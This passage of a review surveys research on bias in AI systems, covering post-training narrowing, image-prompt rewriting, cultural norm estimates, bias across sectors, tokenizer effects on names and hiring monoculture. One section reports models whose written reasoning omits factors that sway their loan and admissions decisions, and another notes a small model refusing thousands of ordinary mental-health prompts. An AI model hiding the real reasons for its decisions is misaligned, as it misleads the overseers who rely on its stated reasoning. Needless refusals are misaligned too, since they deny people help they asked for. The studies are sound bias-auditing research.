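Raters may also favour typical answers because they are typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer the answer that the model gave a higher probability before post-training, even when both answers are equally correct. Their ratings can therefore make what was common in the training data a standard of quality.

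Dierking and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided training using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained copies of three models always to take one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, subjects the researchers had kept out of the training. This was largely the aim, but the models also became progressively worse at taking the other side when told to. They mostly seemed unable rather than unwilling to do so, because they also failed when asked only to identify which answer matched the opposing view.

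The researchers partly reversed the damage in one of the models by giving it a little extra training in recognising both views. Its ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default largely stayed the same. A developer may therefore be able to keep a default and still let users override it. However, the experiment was deliberately extreme. Commercial post-training combines many aims, and nobody knows how much of this loss occurs in ordinary products.

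Researchers also disagree about which part of post-training narrows a model's answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a test in which every stage reduced variety, starting with the imitation of examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that imitation could raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data. The evidence on preference training is more consistent, and shows that it generally reduces variety. The narrowing affects even ordinary requests, so a person who asks "What book should I read next?" will often get suggestions that suit one kind of reader, usually a Western one.

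A model's defaults also include how it treats people. The models in van Nuenen's study used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as Reddit's commenters did. But in 153 cases, many involving abuse or threats, where most of the commenters' replies leaned towards leaving, the models recommended leaving only about half as often as the top-voted human replies. They were more inclined to validate the person's feelings and suggest reflection. Safety training is one plausible cause, but the study did not isolate it. Van Nuenen also tested inexpensive models rather than the most advanced ones, and Reddit is not a neutral standard because its voters reward blunt advice.

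Defaults of this kind also change between releases. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* that versions of the same model family could differ sharply on whether it is acceptable to refuse help to someone with a bad reputation. The internet did not change that much between releases, so at least some of the difference probably comes from what the developers did.

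### Rewritten requests

Balestri's audit of image generators examined only the finished pictures. In January 2026, he submitted four phrases 400 times each to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software then classed the people in the pictures by race and sex. It classed nearly all of them as white whatever the phrase, but the share classed as men, given in the table, depended heavily on the wording.

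| Request | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| All four | 6.3% | 70.6% |

In OpenAI's product, replacing "a human being" with "someone", a phrase most people would treat as interchangeable, changed the pictures from almost entirely male to nearly three-quarters female. An auditor who tried only one phrase could have reported a skew toward men or toward women, depending on the phrase. The people also looked young, with an average apparent age of 26.5 in Google's pictures and 31.7 in OpenAI's.

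The classifier's labels may not be fully reliable. It classified nobody in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, yet those pictures had more varied skin tones than OpenAI's. Make-up and warm lighting may explain part of this mismatch.

Balestri treated both products as black boxes, so his audit cannot show which part of each produced its default. Commercial image generators often contain a language model that rewrites a request before passing it to the image model. For example, if a user types "a living room", the language model adds furniture, light and decoration. Users usually cannot turn this off, and on the ordinary websites they cannot see the rewritten request.

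Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied how three systems, including GPT Image 1.5, rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 requests about everyday matters such as housing, work, holidays and policing. They submitted each request once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That came to 8,960 requests per system.

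The researchers adapted the idea of markedness to places. For each place, they measured how much the rewritten request differed in meaning from the rewritten request with no place named, with zero meaning no difference. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Requests in Finnish about Finland scored as high as 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high. Some difference is desirable, because a person who asks for Italy wants to see Italy. The American and British requests were in English, like the baseline, so translation may account for part of the gap.

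A second measure tested whether the rewriter added the same few words to every request. Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored worst, which complicates the idea that such systems simply favour the West. For these places, the rewriter used at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", in 77% to 96% of requests, whatever the topic. It added pyramids and pharaohs for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico.

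The image models might have drawn chalets anyway, so these patterns do not prove that rewriting causes stereotyped pictures. To test this, the researchers gave the original requests and the versions rewritten by OpenAI's system to two other image models that have no rewriting step. Within each model, only the wording differed. The test covered only English requests that either named no place or were set in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India.

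The rewritten requests led to more stereotyped pictures in both models. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, pubs and cobblestones of Britain, and marigolds of India. In each model, 13 to 15 such features became significantly more common and only one or two became less common. India was a partial exception, because the image models also produced bindis and dhotis from the original wording, so stereotypes can evidently enter both when a request is rewritten and when the image is generated.

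The experiment gives direct evidence of a cause, which most bias audits cannot do. It covers only four English-speaking settings and one company's rewriter, although a smaller test on Switzerland had similar results. Retraining the image model on better pictures would not fix the problem, because the rewriter would still add the stereotype to the request. The company chose to add the rewriter, which is also a language model and presumably learned its stereotypes from its own data and post-training.

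### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Defaults about proper conduct are harder to see than defaults in pictures. To measure them, researchers first need to know what people in different places consider acceptable. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports how 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 settings.

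*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, from September 2026, compares these ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers named a society and asked each model for the average rating people there would give. The estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33 (1 would mean perfect agreement with the survey and 0 no relationship).

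The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write openly about cultural differences over sex and decency but seldom about when it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This would fit the point in *Reading the Room* that enforcing most norms leaves little written record.

Asking in the local language removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the extra variation was not always in the right direction. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic.

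The researchers then left out the name of the society to show the default directly. In three of the four models, the answers were closest to those the same model had given for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these answers with the survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 for closeness. The default was therefore each model's own version of American answers, which differs from what Americans reported in the survey.

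The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative and about 70% of respondents were students. But its results on belief in God and attitudes to gender matched those of representative surveys fairly well across countries, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. A separate study described by PsyPost had similar results, finding large errors in models' estimates of moral values in non-Western populations.

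An earlier study by an overlapping team had a much more favourable result for the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, which 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of participants.

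The comparison favoured the models because they had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A person who disagrees with the average has not made an error. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

Even so, the models tended to make the same mistakes. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9 on average, and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Perhaps it assumed people would be reading a novel during the service, while the participants were thinking of hymn books and scripture. Claude and Gemini also underestimated the rating. Averaging many people's estimates removes much of their error because people make different mistakes, but averaging several models' estimates helped little. An organisation that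 checks one model's judgement against another's may only confirm a mistake they share. Combining people's estimates with models' worked best.

The American and international results are compatible. Many judgements about conduct are widely shared, so a model can correctly rank acts by how acceptable they are within one country and still be wrong about how countries differ. For Americans with typical views, a model's estimate of what is appropriate may be more accurate than a colleague's. People from elsewhere may get an American answer unless they name their society, and even then the model may estimate their norms poorly.

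### Whether a default can be avoided

A developer could fairly reply that some default is unavoidable in any single answer. A picture of a surgeon has to show somebody, and few people would want a chatbot that asked about their country, religion and diet before suggesting a recipe. Dierking and colleagues also accept that a narrow default can be useful if users can override it. Their example is a chatbot that suggests a dish with meat but changes it if the user says they are vegan.

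However, attempts to override a default often fail. In the main test of everyday norms, the models were given each society's name, yet their estimates varied less than half as much as they should have. Naming a country to an image generator can produce stereotypes such as chalets and sombreros. People who match the default get a suitable result without mentioning anything about themselves, while others have to explain who they are and may still get a stereotype. Every system needs some default, but it should also work well for users who depart from it.

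A model's default can also vary from one answer to the next. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to preserve this variety, such as having a model list several plausible answers with their probabilities or training it on a range of good answers. *Diverse Preference Learning* changes the training formula so that a developer can control variety separately, and reports more varied answers with no loss of quality.

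Dierking and colleagues go further and let the developer set a target for how often each point of view should appear. The result is a compromise between the target and what ordinary training would produce. For example, if ordinary training would give a 98/2 split, the target is 50/50, and both count equally, the method multiplies the two figures for each view and takes the square root. This gives 0.7 for the majority view and 0.1 for the minority view, which rescale to a split of 87.5/12.5. In early tests on one small model, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target, though the researchers leave open how to choose the target.

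The three views of bias would lead to different defaults. Pictures of surgeons could match the surgeons working today, the general population or an even split, and the first two vary by country. Advocates of equal treatment might distrust any engineered mix, as they did when Gemini drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era soldiers. But if they want a model to reflect the facts, they also have reason to object when it draws "a person" as white 96% of the time, because most people in the world are not white.

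Varying the default makes much less sense when a system judges people. An employer could not fairly hold half its applicants to one idea of a normal career and half to another, because it would be treating similar people differently. It has to choose one standard, and it should be able to state it and explain why the job requires it.

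## Whether bias in one sector predicts bias in another

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn against assuming that a model found fair in one sector will be fair in another. They use the term "portability trap" for the failure to see that a solution built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Suppose an employer shows that a model treats women and men fairly when it screens job applicants. A bank could save time and money by relying on the employer's test, but the model may still treat women and men unfairly when it assesses loans.

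Selbst and colleagues trace the trap to programmers' training, which teaches them to value code that works anywhere. In programming terms, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an employee will do badly is one task, sorting cases into two classes, so one method with one built-in definition of fairness seems to suit all three. But the consequences of mistakes differ. If a résumé screener lets a weak candidate through, the employer wastes an interview, while a good candidate it rejects loses the chance at the job. In a criminal court, the worse mistake may be rating a harmless defendant as dangerous, because that person can end up in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much to share a system.

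This argument is about what fairness means, and it doesn't show how often a model's bias changes between uses. In most early work on that question, researchers examined whether bias passes from a general-purpose model to the specialised tools that developers build on it. If it does, hiring and lending tools built on the same model may share a bias. Later researchers directly compared how the same model behaves in different sectors.

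### From a general model to a specialised tool

Developers used to specialise a model usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes learned in pre-training turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to guess people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model in several ways, such as weakening its gender associations, adding random noise or skipping pre-training altogether.

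However much gender bias the researchers removed from the base model, the finished tool still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he" rather than "she". The researchers had deleted the pronouns, so the tool presumably relied on proxies such as the word "mother". The fine-tuning data explained the tool's bias much better than the base model did, but evening out the numbers of women's and men's biographies for each occupation in those data also left the bias about the same.

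Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had reached a more hopeful result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained a hate-speech detector with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim", then fine-tuned it on new posts without the penalty. When tested on newspaper sentences that mention social groups but contain no hatred, it wrongly flagged about 19%, compared with 25% for a detector given the same two rounds of training without any penalty. Applying the penalty directly in the final training lowered the figure to 16%. They also found benefits when the second task differed from the first, though the results became less stable when they tried to reduce several biases at once.

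The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues made their correction during a round of fine-tuning, while Steed and colleagues mostly altered the base model before fine-tuning. Both results are consistent with late training strongly influencing bias.

Work on images helps to explain when inherited bias matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained a model to tell women from men and then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photographs to recognise other traits. It ended up more biased than models that had started with less focus on gender for four of 11 traits, including earrings and bags under the eyes, but no more biased for the other seven. Inherited bias was more likely when the trait was hard to see, when it was closely tied to sex in the new photographs, or when there were few photographs. The difference disappeared after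 about 500 examples for earrings and 4,000 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky also cut the bias in one case almost in half, with no loss of accuracy, by changing the mix of photographs used for fine-tuning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that bias can persist even when the fine-tuning data are free of it. Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because Salman and colleagues kept parts of the model fixed during fine-tuning. A firm that adapts a model with few records, or retrains only part of it, may therefore be more likely to inherit the base model's bias than one that retrains the whole model on plenty of data.

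In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built image-captioning and question-answering systems on 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. No measure of bias in the CLIP models consistently predicted bias in the finished systems. One CLIP model was the fourth least gender-biased across a whole collection of photographs but the most biased on those containing guitars. If a model's ranking can change that much within one collection, a difference in measured bias between two sectors may partly reflect the choice of test cases.

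### Adapting a model by instructions alone

Many deployers now adapt a general-purpose model by writing instructions for it, without further training, so no new data overwrite what the model has learned. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Bias after Prompting*. They applied a single measure of bias to both the base model and the finished tool, and suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because researchers had used a different measure for each.

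Their main test used 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which worker the pronoun referred to. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either worker. For each of 40 occupations, bias was the difference between how often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". The researchers measured this first in the model's plain predictions and again after giving it instructions, with and without worked examples.

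Instructions reduced the bias somewhat, but the same occupations remained the most stereotyped. In all four models, the patterns of bias before and after instructions had a correlation of at least 0.94. In the smallest Llama model tested, the average gap fell from 37 percentage points to 28. A different test, on other traits, gave a correlation of at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

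Instructions meant to remove bias worked unevenly. The most successful published method told the model to reason with neutral placeholders and then restore the original terms. It reduced the small Llama model's average gap from about 27 points to 6 and weakened the link to the original pattern. In models from two other companies, that link stayed almost as strong.

A bank that adapts a model only by giving it instructions should therefore expect to inherit much of the model's pattern of bias. But Sivakumar and colleagues compared answers to the same sentences before and after adaptation, and did not test whether a bias about pronouns predicts who will get a loan.

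### One model, nine kinds of use

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) compared eight models across nine kinds of use. They chose or adapted 12 tests that resemble real tasks, such as deciding whether to accept a job applicant whose qualifications stay the same while the stated gender or ethnicity changes. Each test scores fairness from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

The overall score weights each test by how much harm a biased answer could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times, education, recommendations and translation count twice, and news summaries and general chat count once. The score is the weighted average multiplied by 100. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are value judgements and that translating for a doctor, for example, would belong in the top group.

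The table gives selected scores for three of the models.

| Test | Claude 4 Sonnet | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Clinical questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Mental-health risk in social media posts | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Legal judgment | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Education | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Weighted score, all 12 tests (0–100) | 60.7 | 58.5 | 47.5 |

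The three models are almost tied in recruitment, so an employer could reasonably treat them as equally fair. But on mental health, their scores range from 0.10 to 0.78. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias does not transfer predictably and that each use needs its own evaluation.

Comparisons between models on one test are safer than comparisons between tests, because the tests measure different things. Bias in recruitment is measured by gaps in acceptance rates, for instance, while one of the medical tests measures how susceptible a model is to misleading cues, which need not involve social groups. A low score can also result from refusals to answer. One small Llama model refused more than 6,200 mental-health prompts, often ones containing words such as "teenager", and the empty answers lowered its score. The refusals could still harm the people concerned, but they would need a different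 remedy from biased answers.

A high fairness score can also be misleading. In legal judgment, the small Llama models had the smallest gaps between groups, but this was because they did badly for every group. They were much less accurate than the commercial models.

The published scores also allow a rough check of how results in different sectors relate. Across the eight models, recruitment scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with scores on clinical questions and about −0.9 with scores on legal judgment. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, and both figures largely reflect the contrast between large commercial models and small Llama ones. Still, they suggest that a model that does well in one sector can do well in a second and poorly in a third, so each sector needs its own test.

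### Reasons a model leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, but a supervisor who reads it could miss biases that the reasoning doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons, and applies it to seven models and three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university.

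For each task, a separate AI model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might matter, without seeing any decisions. For each factor, software produces two versions of many applications, one with the factor made prominent and one with it reduced or removed. The model being tested decides both versions. If the factor is irrelevant, the few decisions that change should go in either direction about equally often. A clear imbalance indicates that the factor affects the decisions. The researchers set a stricter statistical threshold the more factors they tried.

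The last step is to read the model's reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If the model cites the factor as a reason in more than 30% of these responses, the method discards the factor because its influence is stated. The remaining factors are unstated biases. To test the method, the researchers gave one model 40 hidden biases and 40 that it was told to state openly. The method found 34 of the hidden biases and discarded all 40 open ones.

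Adding a sentence that linked the applicant to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Religion appeared in the reasoning in only about 12% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning for one version was that the applicant's debts were too high, while the reasoning for the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts.

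Some effects recurred on all three tasks. Every unstated gender effect favoured women, and every unstated racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group, usually by two to six points. But a tendency found across many models is a poor guide to any single one. GPT-4.1 favoured women on all three tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured them by about three to five points in hiring, but the method detected no such effect in its loan or admissions decisions. An employer who relied on a bank's loan test of Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore have missed the gender bias in hiring.

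Language effects carried over less well. Three models' loan approval rates were 2.1 to 4.8 points higher when an application suggested good English, though their explanations did not give this as a reason. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose advertisement did not mention languages. Neither effect recurred consistently on the other tasks.

A model can also mention a factor in its reasoning in one sector but omit it in another where it affects decisions. Google's two Gemma models cited ethnicity in their loan reasoning often enough for the method to discard it. In admissions, they favoured minority applicants by about five points but mostly left ethnicity out of their reasons. A supervisor who assumed from the loan files that these models disclose the role of ethnicity would have missed its role in admissions.

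The study's loan and admissions files were synthetic, and its hiring task covered a single software job, so the results might differ for nurses or drivers. The method can find only factors that the first AI model proposes. Changing an application to signal one trait may also change something else, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias.

### A problem with testing by name

Researchers and auditors often change a name to signal a person's sex or ethnicity, which may itself introduce an error. Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces. The tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" in two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against 12 tokenizers. Among about 7,500 of the more common names, 47% of those associated with white people were kept whole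 by at least one tokenizer, compared with only 18% of those associated with Black people. The figures were 50% for men's names and 26% for women's names.

To see whether this matters, Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 whole names with 200 split names of similar length and frequency, from the same ethnic and gender group. They put each name into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a clinical assessment and a loan. Part-way through three models' processing, they measured how likely each model was to describe the person with certain adjectives. They multiplied each adjective's probability by a weight and added the results to get a score. Stronger adjectives counted for more. For the fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13.

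On average, whole names scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.13 for the fellowship and 0.05 for the loan. In the clinical task this was not an advantage, because higher scores corresponded to words such as "worried" and "ill". One of the three models reversed the pattern for loans. By the end of the models' processing, the average gap had also reversed for hiring and the clinical task. The results therefore describe what happens inside a model and cannot show who would get the job or loan.

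By "transfers", Nayeem and Rafiei mean that the effect carries over from one set of names to another within the same task. The gap they measured on half of the pairs predicted most of the gap on the other half. They did not use results from hiring to predict results in lending.

Their finding matters here mainly because it could affect name tests in every sector. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, changed "Neil" to "Neila" in some comparisons. If a tokenizer splits the rarer name, the comparison may mix the effect of gender with that of an unusual spelling. Auditors in hiring and lending could then find similar gaps partly because they used the same names.

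### When more is not better

The same trait can also change decisions in ways that are hard to compare between sectors. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different patient description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that in this study the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

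No clinical reason or guideline supported these differences, which appeared in all nine models. When several hospitals use such models, they may repeat one another's mistakes, as employers may. An extra interview plainly benefits a job applicant, but an extra medical procedure may save a patient's life or expose them to needless risk. If an auditor simply counted how often each group received "more", the models would seem to favour Black patients, homeless patients and rich ones, though for very different things. Someone has to decide what good treatment is in each case before the counts can be interpreted.

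Bias also varies between uses within medicine. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on writing cases for medical students, suggesting diagnoses and treatments, and assessing patients' needs. It found bias in all three tasks, to varying degrees, and more often by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance than by education. This fits the warning from Selbst and colleagues that a system may not transfer from one use to another, even within one field.

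### What a bank can learn from a hiring test

A bank can use the results of a hiring test to decide which biases to test for first. If a model reacts to an applicant's sex or ethnicity in hiring, it can evidently pick up that trait and use it, so the bank has good reason to test for the same effect in loans. Finding no effect in hiring is less informative, because it shows only that the trait had no detectable effect on one task, with one set of instructions and applications. Claude Sonnet 4's results show that an effect may still appear on another task.

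A bias of the same size can have different consequences in different sectors. Suppose a model's reaction to imperfect English lowers a group's success rate by four percentage points in both hiring and lending. An employer that interviews 10% of other applicants would interview 6% of this group, a ratio of 60%. A bank that approves 80% of other applicants would approve 76% of the group, a ratio of 95%. Only the employer would fail the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%.

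The error view is right that sectors can share a cause of bias, such as a base model's stereotypes or a tokenizer's treatment of names, and a developer who fixes it may reduce bias in all of them. But such a fix does not settle whether a particular use is fair, as the norm view holds. The bank still has to test the model on the kind of applications it receives, with its own instructions and cut-off, and decide which differences between borrowers are relevant to repayment.

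## What happens when many organisations rely on similar models

A bank that tests a model on its own loan applications can learn how the model treats those applicants, but not whether every other lender also rejects the people it turns away. That depends on how similar the other lenders' models are.

If ten employers each independently reject 40% of applicants, the chance that someone who applies to all ten is rejected by all of them is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they reject the same 40% of people. Each employer's rejection rate is 40% in both cases, so none would notice the difference in its own records.

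Sharing a model also makes its bias more serious. Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of applicants with career breaks and 40% of everyone else. If they decide independently, only about 1 in 165 applicants with a break is rejected by all ten. The others have to apply more often than people without breaks, but they get an interview somewhere. If the employers share a model, 60% of applicants with breaks get no interviews from any of them.

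Researchers call reliance on the same or closely similar models "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop. Systemic exclusion means that every decision-maker rejects the same person. Real markets fall between the two extremes in the example, because employers have different needs and rarely use identical models.

### A measure of shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far a set of systems fails the same people, which they call outcome homogenization:

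outcome homogenization = share of people who fail at every system ÷ share who would do so by chance

The chance figure is the product of the systems' separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means failures overlap no more than chance would produce. In the ten-employer example, one shared model gives 40% divided by about 0.01%, or roughly 3,800. The ratio can be high even when very few people fail everywhere, so an auditor would also need to look at the share of people who do.

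The researchers then tested whether systems that share parts fail more of the same people. They trained sets of models to make different predictions from US census data, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each model learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Models that shared records generally made wrong predictions about more of the same people, although both kinds of set were about equally accurate. This overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so a test that compared only group averages could have missed it.

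Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects. In one test, the researchers built models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch, fine-tuned others from CLIP, and made a third kind by training only a simple final layer on top of an unchanged CLIP. The models trained from scratch had the most in common, though the researchers had expected them to have the least. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the other models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

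In both the photograph test and a test on text, leaving the general-purpose model unchanged produced more shared failures than fine-tuning all of it. This fits the earlier evidence that a firm may inherit more of a model's bias if it retrains only part of it. The experiments did not cover deployers that only write instructions for a model, but the results give some reason for concern about them too.

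### One vendor, 156 employers

Better evidence comes from real job applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, the company trained a model to pick out people who played like a group of at least 50 current employees, which made existing staff the norm by design.

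The models recommended about 58% of applications. The researchers treated the rest as rejections, because the average position had 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read the ones the software had not recommended.

Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 0.02% would have got none. Some positions were harder to get than others, so the researchers also made the comparison using each position's own rejection rate. Rejection from every position was still clearly more common than expected by chance.

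One likely reason is that the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so several models could score the same performance. Some employers shared a model, but few people applied to two that used the same one, so most of the overlap probably came from separate models that weighed the results in similar ways.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. Because people don't apply for every job, a more realistic simulation had applicants choose among positions that had attracted similar people. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job they applied for below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

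Pooling the results across positions hid racial gaps. Every racial group passed the four-fifths rule in the pooled results, but when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed it for Black applicants. These positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants. The official worked example for New York City's hiring audits appears to pool data in the same way.

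For comparison, the team reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by different companies overlapped no more than chance would predict. The companies did discriminate, but to very different degrees. According to *Picking on the Same Person*, 21% of them accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant who applied to one of the most biased companies might therefore be treated better by the next.

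The comparison is imperfect because Kline's applications were for entry-level jobs and some of the companies probably used screening software too. The pymetrics records also don't measure how well applicants would have done the job, so nobody knows how many of the 4% were good candidates. But the records show that one vendor's models can produce a pattern of rejection that was absent from the best available data on employers in general.

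### Models from different companies

Employers may not avoid this problem by buying from different AI companies, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

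Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so they were usually wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Overlapping training data and similar post-training and designs could all contribute, though some answers may have leaked into the models' training data.

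Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5%, compared with about 2% predicted from the overlap between pairs of models. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but an employer who uses several models to catch one another's mistakes should not rely on pairwise comparisons.

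Some of this agreement may reflect the difficulty of the questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, and allowed for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But this correction can hide real overlap, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the overlap seemed to disappear, since any question that all of those models missed counted as hard. It reappeared when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest, and that researchers can't determine which explanation is right from the existing data.

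When every model rejects an applicant, the reason affects the remedy, though it makes no immediate difference to the applicant. If the CV is hard to judge, the employer needs more information about the person, but this may not help if the models share a fault.

Kim and colleagues also tested what such overlap would do in hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer applicants than using a single model, but still far more than independent decisions would. Some of these rejections were reasonable,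 because some applicants were a poor fit for the work.

### Ten models before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the overlap between language models comes from. They tested models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, and compared each base model, which had only been through pre-training, with the version its developer released after post-training.

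The researchers generated job vacancies and candidates from real data on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. In each test, a model read one vacancy and two profiles and chose whom to call for interview. One profile stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions with identical qualifications but different signals of race, sex and age. Names signalled race and sex, and the graduation year put the candidate either under 35 or over 45. The researchers ran each version 20 times and reversed the order of the profiles in half the runs, because models can favour whichever candidate comes first. With ten tests per occupation, they ran each model 121,600 times.

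Most of the models favoured younger candidates, and post-training strengthened this preference. On average, post-trained models called back older candidates 3.6 percentage points less often than the base models. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction, and the other two moved slightly the other way. IBM's model went from no age bias to a gap of 10 points. The models also tended to favour Black and female candidates, but post-training did not change those preferences consistently.

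Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference had been random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

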